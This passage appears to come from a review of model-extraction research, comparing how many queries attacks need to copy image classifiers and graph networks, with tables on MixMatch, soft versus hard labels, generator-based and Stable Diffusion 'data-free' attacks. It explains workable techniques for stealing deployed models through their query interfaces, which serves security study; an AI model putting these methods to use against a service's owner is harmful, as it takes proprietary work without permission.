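The MixMatch curves are flatter, however. A power law with no floor, fitted to the disagreement, has an exponent of only 0.22 for MixMatch on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.47 for ordinary training. On SVHN the exponents are 0.15 and 0.49. MixMatch's advantage therefore shrinks as the query budget grows. If the ordinary CIFAR-10 curve continued at the same slope, ordinary training would need about 5,000 queries to match MixMatch at 250 (20 times as many) and about 20,000 to match it at 4,000 (five times as many). An adversary who could query every image would have no unlabelled ones left for MixMatch to use, so the method helps most when the adversary has many images and few queries.

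These results assume that the adversary has all the victim's training images and lacks only their labels. Few real adversaries would have these images, and MixMatch may work much less well without them, because it guesses one of the victim's classes for every image. A photograph of a teapot, for example, belongs to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so any confident guess would be wrong. An adversary who did have the training images might not need the victim at all, since 250 human labels at 4 cents each would cost only $10.

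Jagielski's team also tried a simpler method on the victim trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They queried it with a tenth of ImageNet and trained the copy to match its answers. They also rotated the remaining photographs and trained the copy to recognise how far each had been turned. This task requires no labels, but the network has to learn what objects look like to do it. Adding the rotation task raised the top-5 accuracy of a ResNet-200 copy from 84.81% to 86.17%, about the same gain as they had got by training on the victim's answers instead of human labels. A ResNet-50 copy gained only 0.05 percentage points.

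Starting from public weights also lets the copy learn features without using queries. Oliynyk's experiments show how this changes the accuracy curve. The victim was a SimpleNet trained from scratch, and the copies were a SimpleNet also trained from scratch and a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights. All queries used original data, and the victim returned hard labels.

| Queries | Fidelity, SimpleNet from scratch | Fidelity, pre-trained ResNet-18 |
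|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.39% | 81.31% |
| 5,000 | 73.01% | 87.37% |
| 10,000 | 79.93% | 89.95% |
| 20,000 | 86.33% | 91.15% |
| 45,000 | 90.61% | 91.71% |

The pattern resembles MixMatch's. With 1,000 queries, the pre-trained copy did slightly better than the copy without pre-training did with 10,000, but by 45,000 its lead was only 1.1 points. The two architectures also differ, so the pre-trained weights may not account for the whole gap. Neither pre-training nor MixMatch appears to raise the copy's maximum accuracy much in these experiments. Features that the adversary gets elsewhere replace those the copy would have learned from early queries, so they matter less once the transfer set is large enough for the copy to learn the same features from it.

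*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with query selection. A graph network has an encoder, which turns each item and its links into a list of numbers, and a small head, which classifies the item from those numbers. The team obtained the encoder without querying the victim. For graphs where the copy must handle new items, they gave the encoder random weights, because earlier work had found this nearly as good as training. On a dataset of Reddit posts, a random encoder with a trained head was 93.3% accurate, compared with 94.0% for a trained encoder. For fixed graphs, where random weights do worse, they trained the encoder on unlabelled data.

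They then used the encoder's output to group the items into as many clusters as they had queries, and queried one item from each cluster. The victim's answers were needed only to train the head. On the Physics dataset, 100 queries gave a copy with 91% accuracy, whereas the best earlier method needed about 5,000 queries and the victim's internal representations. As with MixMatch, the adversary's data came from the same distribution as the victim's. The task also suits the method unusually well, since a random encoder with a fully trained head already scores 93.7% on Physics. Classifying photographs requires far better features than random weights can supply, so 100 queries would be unlikely to produce as accurate a copy of an image classifier.

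### Fuller answers

The adversary chooses the queries and whether to use unlabelled images, but the service controls how much information each answer contains. Orekondy's team measured how much accuracy the copy loses when the service returns less, querying their Caltech256 victim with up to 40,000 ImageNet photographs. The table shows the copy's accuracy as a share of its accuracy when the service returned all 256 probabilities.

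| Victim returns | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Top class only, no probability | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| Top two probabilities | 0.91 |
| Top five probabilities | 0.96 |
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |

Most of the useful information is therefore in the first few probabilities. Jagielski's results on ImageNet are consistent with this. With a tenth of the photographs, a ResNet-200 copy had a top-5 accuracy of 85.00% when the victim returned five probabilities and 84.81% when it returned all 1,000.

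Reports of how much hard labels cost the adversary vary widely. In their list of earlier attacks, Oliynyk's team give two results from Atli and colleagues for CIFAR-10 at 100,000 queries: 88.2% accuracy with probabilities and 53.6% with labels. Taken together, these suggest a loss of about 35 points. But the two figures come from different experiments. When Atli's team compared the two kinds of answer directly, the copy trained on probabilities scored 71.1%, so the labels themselves account for only about half of the gap. These are their direct comparisons for all five victims:

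| Victim | Classes | Full probabilities | Top class only | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | 256 | 68.5% | 41.9% | 0.61 |
| CUBS200 | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| Diabetic5 | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92 |

Atli's team conclude that the loss of accuracy is severe for victims with 200 or more classes and low or zero for the rest. Their own CIFAR-10 result contradicts this, because the copy lost a quarter of its accuracy with only ten classes, so something besides the number of classes must also matter. For Caltech256, their copy kept 0.61 of its accuracy with labels alone, well below Orekondy's range for the same dataset and source of queries.

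Pal's team made the comparison at 10,000 queries, reporting the best selection rule in each case. Their label-only results at larger budgets also show roughly how many hard labels would match 10,000 soft ones:

| Victim | Fidelity, top class only | Fidelity, full probabilities | Hard labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.80% | 98.61% | more than 30,000 |
| FashionMNIST | 73.51% | 82.13% | about 17,000 |
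| CIFAR-10 | 64.20% | 77.29% | about 25,000 |
| Traffic signs | 72.71% | 86.90% | just over 30,000 |

Full probabilities improved a copy's accuracy as much as making 1.7 to somewhat more than three times as many queries. For CIFAR-10, they helped far more than any selection rule did. Pal's traffic-sign copy gained 14 points from them, whereas Atli's gained less than one. Atli's victim and copy both started from ImageNet weights, and Pal's did not. This may explain the difference, because a copy that already has good features needs less information from each answer.

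The benefit of soft labels also depends on the images the adversary uses. Soft labels barely helped Shafran's adversary, who had the victim's own training images. They add much more information when the image is an unrelated photograph, because its top class may be nearly arbitrary. Returning only the top class therefore slows down an adversary with unrelated photographs much more than one with the victim's training images.

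The effect of fuller answers on the shape of the curve is less clear. Pal's figures are consistent with a shift to the left, since copies trained on more hard labels eventually matched those trained on soft labels for two of the four victims. But on Caltech256, Orekondy's team found that the copy lost at least 16% of its accuracy with hard labels at every number of queries they tried. If soft labels only shifted the curve, that loss should shrink as both curves flatten. Hard labels may therefore also lower the copy's maximum accuracy when the queries are unrelated photographs, but 40,000 queries are too few to tell.

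## Experiments that query with generated images

An adversary who has no suitable photographs can make images to use as queries. Random noise, the simplest choice, works only on easy tasks. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, used it to copy a house-number classifier, and the copy reached 84% accuracy. When Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, tried noise on a CIFAR-10 classifier, the copy scored 10%, which is no better than chance. Both teams therefore trained another network to produce the queries. Researchers call this data-free extraction because the adversary collects no images.

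### A generator trained against the copy

The extra network, called the generator, turns a list of random numbers z into an image. The victim and the copy both classify the image, and a loss L measures how far apart their answers are. Training adjusts the copy to lower L and the generator to raise it:

min_C max_G E[L(V(G(z)), C(G(z)))]

Here V is the victim, C the copy and G the generator, and E is the average over z. The generator learns to make images on which the copy still disagrees with the victim. Once the copy matches the victim on those, the generator has to find others. The formula doesn't require the images to look like photographs.

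The copy's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of loss. With 20 million queries to a CIFAR-10 victim, Truong's team got a copy with 76.7% accuracy using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and 88.1% using the sum of absolute differences between the logits. When the copy's output is close to the victim's, the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the difference, so its gradient fades as the copy improves and the generator gets little signal to learn from. The absolute difference avoids this because its slope stays constant. The victim returned only probabilities, but the team recovered the logits almost exactly by taking the logarithm of each probability and subtracting the average of those logarithms, which works because the victims' logits average close to zero.

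### Why the attack needs millions of queries

To train the generator, the adversary needs to know how L would change if each pixel changed. This depends on the victim's gradients, which the service keeps hidden, so both teams estimate them from extra queries. They move the image x a small distance ε in a random direction u, query the victim again and compare the losses. With m directions, the estimate is

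g = (d/m) Σᵢ [(L(x + εuᵢ) − L(x)) / ε] uᵢ

where d is the number of values in the image, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Ordinary backpropagation then carries g from the image back to the generator's weights.

Training the generator takes m + 1 queries per image, and training the copy takes one. In each round, Kariyappa and colleagues update the generator once and the copy five times, with 128 images per update and m = 10 directions. A round therefore takes 128 × (11 + 5) = 2,048 queries, 69% of them for the generator. A budget of 30 million queries allows about 14,600 rounds.

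Truong and colleagues used one direction, which cuts the generator's share of the queries to 29%. The estimate is very rough, but it always points towards a higher loss. When they reversed the estimate at random half the time, the copy never got past 20% accuracy. The copy reached 85% accuracy after 10 million queries with one direction and after 20 million with ten. Kariyappa's team, who used the divergence as their loss, found instead that using fewer than ten directions hurt their CIFAR-10 copy.

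Hidden gradients account for only part of the number of queries needed. Kariyappa and colleagues repeated their attack with the victim's true gradients, and accuracy rose by just 3.8% on average with budgets of 1.25 to 20 million queries. At 30 million, the difference was negligible. *MEGEX* (2021) covers services that reveal gradients as explanations of their answers, so the attacker doesn't have to estimate them. Oliynyk and colleagues list its CIFAR-10 copies at 72.1% accuracy with 1 million queries, 90.4% with 10 million and 92.3% with 20 million. These results are better than Truong's but still take millions of queries.

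Many of the remaining queries are probably needed because the generator and the copy both begin with random weights, so the copy has to learn all its visual features from images that are noise at first. The images also keep changing, which makes the copy forget earlier ones. Kariyappa's team countered this by retraining the copy on stored answers, which uses no extra queries and raised accuracy by 7.3% on average. A variant of their attack that used 100 of the victim's training images saved far more, needing between 2 and 24 times fewer queries.

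### Results from 2020 to 2024

Gradient estimation fails when the victim returns only labels, because a tiny change to an image rarely changes its label. In *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022) avoided this problem by using the copy's gradients in place of the victim's. Their generator first learns to imitate 50,000 drawings of random triangles, rectangles, circles and ellipses on plain backgrounds. It then learns to spread its images evenly over the classes, which added about six points of accuracy. The attack used 8 million queries, compared with 4 billion for an earlier label-only method. DisGUIDE, a 2023 attack, did better, also with 8 million queries.

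| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Victim returns | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| Truong and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | Probabilities | 30 million | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Probabilities | 20 million | 95.6% | 91.2% |
| Sanyal and colleagues | Labels | 8 million | 95.6% | 84.5% |
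| DisGUIDE | Labels | 8 million | 95.5% | 87.9% |

The DisGUIDE figures come from the comparison by Oliynyk and colleagues, which also lists Sanyal's 91.2% at 8 million queries. Sanyal's original paper gives 20 million.

Truong's copy was still gaining about three points per doubling between 20 and 30 million queries. Sanyal's team report that their label-only copies level off within 8 million queries, and this one did so 11 points below the victim. The accuracy at which a copy levels off depends on what the generator imitates. When they replaced the drawings with photographs from 40 unrelated classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the copy reached 92.1%. When the victim was instead trained on CIFAR-100 and was 78.5% accurate, the copy reached 43.6% with drawings and 72.8% with CIFAR-10 photographs.

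Later methods try to make the generated images more useful. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing in Hard Label* that when the generator and the copy cooperate, the generator often makes images the copy already classifies with confidence. Their method tries to generate images near the victim's decision boundaries instead. *CaBaGe* (2024) combines several generators and balances the classes, and improves on DisGUIDE's label-only CIFAR-10 accuracy by 1.35%.

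Other teams have had trouble reproducing the early results. Truong and colleagues reran Kariyappa's attack without the original code, which Kariyappa's team declined to share, and reached only 45.6% accuracy with 20 million queries. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stealix*, reran Truong's attack with 20 million queries and reached 23.7%. They attribute the low score to rounding. Both early attacks set ε to 0.001, which changes each of an image's 3,072 values by about 0.00002 on a scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary 8-bit image can only represent steps of about 0.008, some 400 times larger, so rounding erases the change in nearly every pixel. Zhuang's threat model also gives the attacker only labels, which may have contributed to the low score. Even so, attacks that estimate gradients may work far less well on services that accept only ordinary image files.

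At the $1 to $2 per thousand queries that commercial services charged, 20 million queries would cost $20,000 to $40,000, while human labels for all of CIFAR-10 cost about $2,400. Truong's team note that their query budgets exclude the queries used to tune the attack.

### Images from a text-to-image model

In 2025, Oliynyk and colleagues replaced the trained generator with Stable Diffusion, a public model that makes images from written descriptions (prompts). Making the images this way takes no queries. Most prompts were as simple as "cat photo". Because "bird photo" kept producing birds of the same size and colour, the team also used prompts that named about 30 kinds of bird. They added lists of things to avoid to the prompts, such as extra limbs and blurred backgrounds.

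The table gives the fidelity of their ResNet-18 copies on real CIFAR-10 test photographs. The copies started from ImageNet weights, and the victims returned only labels. "Selected" means the attack chose varied images near the copy's decision boundaries, as in Pal's combined rule. The attack used every image at 45,000 queries, so selection does not apply there.

| Queries | SimpleNet victim, random | SimpleNet victim, selected | ResNet-34 from scratch, random | ResNet-34 from scratch, selected | ResNet-34 pre-trained, random | ResNet-34 pre-trained, selected |
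|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65.9% | 64.1% | 66.3% | 68.2% | 67.1% | 68.2% |
| 5,000 | 70.6% | 70.4% | 69.5% | 72.7% | 72.1% | 70.0% |
| 10,000 | 72.9% | 76.1% | 73.4% | 78.6% | 70.6% | 75.6% |
| 20,000 | 76.4% | 77.7% | 76.2% | 78.8% | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 45,000 | 78.8% | – | 77.3% | – | 74.0% | – |

With 10,000 selected images, the copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch was 78.5% accurate. Sanyal's label-only attack used 800 times as many queries to produce a copy that was six percentage points more accurate. At commercial prices, the 10,000 queries would cost $10 to $20, and Sanyal's would cost $8,000 to $16,000.

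After that, accuracy stops rising. The copy was 78.9% accurate with 20,000 selected images and 77.1% with all 45,000. When Oliynyk's team compare their attack with earlier ones, they give 78.5% for 45,000 queries, but their detailed results for this copy and victim with that many queries range from 77.1% to 78.0%. On any of these figures, the last 35,000 queries did not make the copy more accurate.

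### Why these curves are flat or uneven

The generated images are too easy and too similar to one another. With 45,000 queries, the copy of the pre-trained ResNet-34 agreed with its victim on 97.5% of new generated images but only 74.0% of real test photographs. More images from the same prompts could remove at most the remaining 2.5% disagreement on generated images. Most of the disagreement on photographs comes from the difference between generated images and photographs, the Δ term in the domain-adaptation bound.

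The labels also carried little information. The pre-trained ResNet-34 victim assigned 96.8% of the held-out generated images to the class named in the prompt, which the adversary already knew. SimpleNet, the least accurate victim, did so for 88.5%, so its labels carried more information about how it differs from an ideal classifier. This may be why SimpleNet gave the best copy at 45,000 queries and the pre-trained ResNet-34 the worst. With CINIC-10 photographs, the order was reversed.

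With random selection, fidelity to the pre-trained victim fell between 5,000 and 20,000 queries and then rose again. Flatness does not explain this dip. When Oliynyk and colleagues used a ResNet-34 copy with the same images and victim, fidelity rose with each increase in the number of queries, from 66.5% to 67.1%, 69.8%, 71.8% and 76.4%.

The random choice of test photographs is unlikely to be the cause, since the standard error with 10,000 photographs is less than half a percentage point. Differences between training runs could be the cause. The team tested 180 configurations per victim, one for each combination of three copy architectures, three image sources, five budgets and four ways of choosing queries, so each result apparently comes from a single run.

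Tuning may have made this worse, because the team chose training settings by the misleading scores on generated validation images. Two settings that score 97% on generated images could differ by several points on photographs. Without repeated runs, the curve supports a gain of about seven points between 1,000 and 45,000 queries, but it is weak evidence for how accuracy changes in between.

### How much the public models contribute

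These attacks are "data-free" only in the sense that the adversary collects no images. Stable Diffusion learned to draw cats and lorries from a vast number of captioned web images, and the copy starts from weights trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The adversary also needs to know the names of the victim's classes to write the prompts.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, provide the missing baseline, the accuracy of a copy trained without the victim. They generated 200,000 images from prompts of the form "a photo of a cat" and trained a ResNet-18 to recognise the class in the prompt. It was 80.6% accurate on CIFAR-10 before any queries to the victim. They then trained it further on some of those images, labelled by a victim with about 94% accuracy.

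| Label-only queries | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% |
| 5,000 | 81.5% |
| 10,000 | 84.2% |
| 200,000 | 87.9% |

The first 5,000 queries added about one point. The paper's text also gives 87% at 5,000 queries, but its results table, averaged over three seeds, gives 81.5%. Between 10,000 and 200,000 queries, accuracy rose by only 0.8 points per doubling. The final accuracy still matches DisGUIDE's and took a fortieth as many queries to reach.

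Skipping the initial training cut accuracy at 5,000 queries to 47.9%. In another test, on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the copy scored 73.6% after 30 queries, or three per class, so almost all of its accuracy must have come from the generated images and their prompts. Shi's team contrast their results with those of earlier attacks, which scored 11% to 13% on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 queries. But 5,000 queries are enough for fewer than three rounds of Kariyappa's attack, so the low scores show only that nobody can train a generator from scratch with so few queries.

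Querying the victim raises the copy's accuracy more when the victim returns probabilities or when the task is harder. With probabilities, 5,000 queries raised the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy to 88.8%, about eight points above its starting level. On CIFAR-100, the copy started at 45.5% and reached 60.5% with 150,000 labels.

Calling these attacks data-free is misleading because they rely on public models. Anyone can download those models, however, so the attacks are still a risk to an owner whose model classifies everyday photographs. The earlier generators fit the name better, although *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) counts even Sanyal's drawn shapes as data.

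The objection matters more in practice for specialised models, where public generators cover the task less well. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images sorted by land use. Prompts made from class names produced generic pictures without the satellite view, and the copy reached 51.2% accuracy with 500 queries per class. Their own method needs no class names, but it does need one real image per class. It finds a prompt that fits the real image with the help of a vision-language model, which scores how well text matches an image. Stable Diffusion makes ten pictures from the prompt, and the victim model labels them. The method keeps and recombines the image sets that led to the prompts whose pictures most often get the intended label.

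This raised accuracy on EuroSAT to 65.9%, compared with 95.6% for a copy trained on the victim's own images at the same budget. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 49.6% and 76.7%.

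## Comparisons across architectures, datasets and papers

Most of the curves discussed so far come from studies that differ in several ways, so a gap between two curves rarely has a single cause. Oliynyk and colleagues avoided much of this problem in a 2025 experiment. They ran 180 attacks on each of three CIFAR-10 victim models, varying the conditions systematically and using the same test photographs throughout.

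### Larger and smaller copies

The table gives the accuracy of copies of the SimpleNet victim, made with randomly chosen original data. The cleanest comparison of size is between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, which belong to one family and have 18 and 34 layers. Both of these copies started from ImageNet weights, while the SimpleNet copies started from scratch.

| Queries | SimpleNet copy | ResNet-18 copy | ResNet-34 copy |
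|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50.26% | 82.20% | 81.70% |
| 5,000 | 72.01% | 89.33% | 88.37% |
| 10,000 | 78.84% | 92.05% | 92.60% |
| 20,000 | 85.38% | 93.46% | 94.64% |
| 45,000 | 90.27% | 95.28% | 96.29% |

The two ResNet curves cross between 5,000 and 10,000 queries. The smaller network makes the better copy at 1,000 queries and the larger one does at 45,000, so a researcher who tested at only one of these query counts would miss the reversal. The fidelity curves also cross, but between 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

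A lead of half a point from a single training run could be noise. However, the team made the same comparison for three victims and three sources of images, which gives nine cases at each budget:

| Queries | Cases in which the ResNet-34 copy was more accurate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 of 9 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 9 |
| 10,000 | 6 of 9 |
| 20,000 | 8 of 9 |
| 45,000 | 9 of 9 |

The cases are not independent because they share images, but a rise from two to nine is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger network can represent finer distinctions between classes and needs more examples to learn them.

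Oliynyk's team conclude that an adversary should choose an architecture to suit the transfer set and ignore the size of the victim. They argue that more images, or harder ones, justify a larger copy. Their results support the first half of this advice better than the second. The ResNet-34 copy won 11 of 15 cases with CINIC-10, which has the hardest images, 9 of 15 with the original data, and 7 of 15 with generated images, which are the easiest. This order fits their argument, but single runs could easily produce differences of this size.

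The results show that the copy need not have the same architecture as the victim. With 45,000 original images, a ResNet-34 copy agreed with the SimpleNet victim on 91.95% of test photographs, compared with 90.61% for a SimpleNet copy. To find a suitable architecture, the team suggest training each candidate on the original data with its true labels, which is easy for the victim's owner but not for most adversaries, who lack that data.

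Orekondy and colleagues had found earlier that larger copies do better. They used up to 40,000 ImageNet photographs to copy two victim models trained on Caltech256, a ResNet-34 and a VGG-16 (an older design), and tried seven architectures for the copy. AlexNet, the oldest, did worst against both victims, and the much deeper ResNet-101 and DenseNet-161 did best. The copy did not need to share the victim's architecture family, since a ResNet-34 copied the VGG-16 about as well as a VGG-16 copied the ResNet-34.

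This is compatible with the later finding, because Caltech256 has 256 classes and the ImageNet photographs were very varied, so the copy had a lot to learn. But the experiment does not isolate size. AlexNet has about 61 million weights and ResNet-101 about 45 million, so the number of weights cannot explain the order. The deeper networks were also better ImageNet classifiers, and part of their lead may come from better starting weights. When Orekondy's team copied a commercial face-analysis service, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101 copies performed about equally well.

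### Pre-trained victims and copies

The victim's starting weights also affect a copy's fidelity. The next table shows how many points of fidelity a copy gained or lost at 45,000 queries when its victim was the pre-trained ResNet-34 (97.14% accurate) instead of the one trained from scratch (93.61%).

| Copy | Original data | CINIC-10 | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet, from scratch | −1.1 | −4.3 | −17.3 |
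| ResNet-18, pre-trained | +2.0 | +2.1 | −3.3 |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | +3.3 | +3.0 | −1.1 |

With real photographs, the pre-trained copies matched the pre-trained victim better, and the SimpleNet copy, which was trained from scratch, matched it worse. Oliynyk and colleagues infer that an adversary benefits from training the copy the way the owner trained the victim. They say the SimpleNet copy did worse because it learned the pre-trained victim's mistakes less well.

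Their figures for original data suggest a different explanation. The SimpleNet copy was about 90% accurate whichever ResNet-34 had labelled its images. It got right 94.4% of the photographs that the from-scratch victim got right, but only 91.7% of those that the pre-trained victim got right. The better victim presumably classified more hard photographs correctly, and the copy could not match it on those. The copy also reproduced a smaller share of the pre-trained victim's mistakes (44%, compared with 48% for the from-scratch victim), but the pre-trained victim made so few mistakes that this lowered fidelity by only about a tenth of a point.

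The 17-point loss with generated images probably has another cause too, since the pre-trained victim's labels added little information beyond the prompts. The ResNet copies also lost fidelity with generated images.

The practical advice to match the owner's training is also doubtful. Against the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a pre-trained ResNet-34 copy still had higher fidelity than the SimpleNet copy with all three image sources:

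| Images | SimpleNet copy, from scratch | ResNet-34 copy, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 91.41% | 93.50% |
| CINIC-10 | 85.98% | 90.26% |
| Generated | 68.34% | 77.44% |

These copies differed in both architecture and starting weights. Training a ResNet-34 copy from scratch would separate the two effects, but none of the 180 attacks did this. On the existing evidence, an adversary who can get good public weights should use them, regardless of how the owner trained the victim.

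### Comparing datasets

The same number of queries may be a large budget for one victim and a small one for another. To compare budgets, Oliynyk and colleagues divide the number of queries by the number of examples in the victim's training set and call the result the query score. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 45,000 queries to a victim trained on it give a score of 0.9, and 20 million give a score of 400. They reviewed 47 papers on image classifiers and found that most attacks had scores between 0.01 and 1, while data-free attacks that used millions of queries had scores of at least 100.

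The query score is easiest to interpret when the adversary has original data, because at a score of 1 the adversary then has as many labelled examples as the owner had, from the same source. In this case, the copies made by Orekondy and colleagues reached fairly similar shares of their victims' accuracy (0.92 to 1.05), although the training sets ranged from 6,000 to 34,100 images.

With unrelated photographs, the score is a much poorer guide. These are the same four victims after 60,000 ImageNet queries:

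| Victim | Training images | Query score | Queries per class | Copy's accuracy as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUBS200 | 6,000 | 10.0 | 300 | 0.89 |
| Indoor67 | 14,300 | 4.2 | 896 | 0.89 |
| Caltech256 | 23,300 | 2.6 | 234 | 0.96 |
| Diabetic5 | 34,100 | 1.8 | 12,000 | 0.82 |

The bird classifier had the highest query score, but the Caltech256 copy matched its victim more closely with about a quarter of that score. Queries per class are an even worse predictor of the copy's quality, since Diabetic5 had by far the most and produced the worst copy. ImageNet has many everyday objects like those in Caltech256 but no retinas, and this difference in relevance mattered more than either ratio.

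The size of a training set reflects the owner's budget as well as the difficulty of the task. If the owner of the bird classifier had collected 12,000 photographs, the adversary's same 60,000 queries would have had a query score of 5 instead of 10.

Counting queries per class makes more sense when the images come from the victim's own task, because the copy then needs some examples of each class. The review by Oliynyk and colleagues cites an experiment by Okada's team in which the adversary copied the victim's behaviour on only some of its classes. The copy scored higher than one covering all the classes with the same number of queries. Part of the gain may have come from having fewer classes to confuse with one another.

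Another proposed measure is the number of queries per weight in the victim. It suits attacks that solve for the weights, such as the exact recovery by Jagielski's team, which took about twelve queries per parameter, but it is misleading for distillation. In the 2025 experiment, 45,000 queries amounted to 0.009 per weight for SimpleNet and 0.002 for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, but copies with the same architecture as their victims agreed with the ResNet-34 on 93.5% of photographs and with SimpleNet on 90.6%. The measure also cannot explain the differences between Orekondy's four victims, because they all had the same architecture.

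Researchers also compare attacks on different victims by relative accuracy, which is the copy's accuracy divided by the victim's. For equally accurate copies, it is lower when the victim is more accurate. Oliynyk's team made three ResNet-18 copies with 45,000 original images. The copies were almost equally accurate, but their relative accuracies were 1.04, 1.02 and 0.98, only because their victims differed. Researchers who report only relative accuracy could therefore make an attack look better by choosing a less accurate victim.

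Attacks generally work better on MNIST than on harder datasets, so results on an easy dataset cannot substitute for results on a hard one, even when they are expressed as ratios. The review found that 45 of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10, MNIST or FashionMNIST, and only 8 used CIFAR-100.

### Comparing papers

Many papers use CIFAR-10, which at least allows comparisons between them on a single dataset. Oliynyk and colleagues collected results for CIFAR-10 victims and grouped them by query budget, source of images and the form of the victim's answers. The table shows the fidelity of copies made with 10,000 to 12,800 queries. The three results with a victim accuracy of 93.6% are the team's own.

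| Images | Victim returns | Fidelity | Victim's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Labels | 91.9% | 93.6% |
| Original | Not stated | 83.6% | Above 91% |
| Problem-domain | Labels | 86.0% | 93.6% |
| Generated | Labels | 78.6% | 93.6% |
| Unrelated | Probabilities | 77.3% and 77.8% | Not stated |
| Unrelated | Labels | 64.2%, 74.1% and 75.4% | Not stated |

For about the same number of queries, fidelity varies by 28 points. The source of the images appears to explain most of this variation. The form of the victim's answers also matters, but how much depends on the attack. When the victim returned only labels, the fidelity of Pal's copy fell from 77.3% to 64.2%. InverseNet, which tries to reconstruct the victim's training images and use them as queries, produced a copy whose fidelity fell only from 77.8% to 75.4%.

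The comparison has no column for the copy's starting weights, which affects one of its main conclusions. Oliynyk's team report that their generated images gave better copies than any earlier attack that used unrelated photographs and fewer than 20,000 queries. But their copy was a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights, and Pal's copies did not. When the team trained SimpleNet copies from scratch on 10,000 generated images, fidelity was between 38.3% and 48.6%, well below Pal's 64.2%. So among copies without pre-training, unrelated photographs did better, though the architectures also differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

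The team's own results have a further advantage over the others. The team tried three methods of improving the queries, and for generated images the comparison uses the best score among them at each budget up to 20,000 queries. At 5,000 queries, the best method reached 74.3% accuracy, compared with 72.8% and 70.8% for the other two and 69.4% for random selection. With one run of each, some of the best method's lead is probably luck, and an adversary without the test set would not have known which method to pick.

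Attacks can match on every listed condition and still produce copies with very different accuracies. Attacks in two papers used labels and unrelated photographs, one with 8,000 queries and the other with slightly more. Their victims were 90.5% and 91.8% accurate, but one copy was 31.2% accurate and the other, made with an attack called Marich, was 71.7% accurate. "Unrelated photographs" is a broad description, and the comparison doesn't specify which photograph collections or starting weights were used.

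Two other attacks used 1,000 original images and full probabilities. One copy reached 82.3% and the other, from Jagielski's team, reached 90.6%. Both attacks made the same number of queries, but Jagielski's team used MixMatch and so trained its copy on far more images.

When conditions match closely, results can agree well. Pape's team and Oliynyk's both queried with original images and received labels, from victims with accuracies of 93.7% and 93.6%. Pape's copy reached 94.1% fidelity with about 25,000 queries, and Oliynyk's reached 92.9% with 20,000. At the slope of Oliynyk's curve, another 5,000 queries would add about 0.3 points, bringing the two results within about a point of each other. The 25,000 figure is an estimate, based on a statement that the attack used half the training set.

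Fidelity has risen steadily among attacks that use unrelated photographs, labels and 30,000 queries. Pal's copy reached 78.4%, Black-Box Dissector (2022) reached 82.1%, and Army of Thieves (2024) reached 84.1%. The victims of the last two had similar accuracies, 91.6% and 92.2%, but differences in victims or training could still explain the two-point gap between them. The full rise of nearly six points is better evidence of improvement, though the accuracy of Pal's victim is missing.

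Data-free attacks are the most closely matched group because later teams chose victims as accurate as those in earlier work. With 20 million queries and full probabilities, three attacks on victims of about 95.5% accuracy produced copies that were 88.1%, 91.3% and 94.0% accurate. These gaps are more likely to come from the attack methods.

Some query counts in the comparison are rough guesses. One paper on a data-free attack gave no query count but estimated that the attack would cost $360,000 on Amazon's service. At a 2023 price of about 0.1 cents per query, that would buy more than 300 million queries. Oliynyk's team cautiously entered "more than 1 million" because prices may have changed. The query score could be just over 20 or more than 6,000, depending on which count is used.

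Few papers have closely matching setups. In the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, a quarter of the 24 categories were empty and more than half held at most three papers. Papers in the same category may still differ in the copy's starting weights, which the categories leave out because so few papers report them. Among the 18 papers that do, copies were trained from scratch in nine, from pre-trained weights in seven and both ways in two. In the other papers, the copy could have started either way, and in the 2025 experiment the pre-trained copies were about 30 points more accurate than the from-scratch ones at 1,000 queries.

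Comparing results between papers is sound only if the victim's accuracy, the images, the form of the answers, the copy's starting weights and any extra unlabelled data are all similar. Otherwise, it is safer to compare results within each paper. For example, two papers with different victims can still each show whether a change in the attack reduces the number of queries needed.

### Graph networks and vision transformers

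The review counted 97 papers on model extraction, including attacks on text classifiers, recommender systems and driving software, but found the work outside image classification too scattered to support general conclusions. Graph networks are among the better-studied targets outside image classification.

Podhajski and colleagues attacked graph networks on several datasets with the same budget of 100 items, which makes the datasets easier to compare. The adversary chose the items by clustering and received only their labels. The victim used the SAGE design and the copy used GCN, which combines information from an item's neighbours in a different way.

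| Dataset | Classes | Queries per class | Victim's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 5 | 20 | 96.0% | 91.2% | 0.95 |
| Photo | 8 | 12.5 | 93.0% | 86.8% | 0.93 |
| WikiCS | 10 | 10 | 72.5% | 65.5% | 0.90 |
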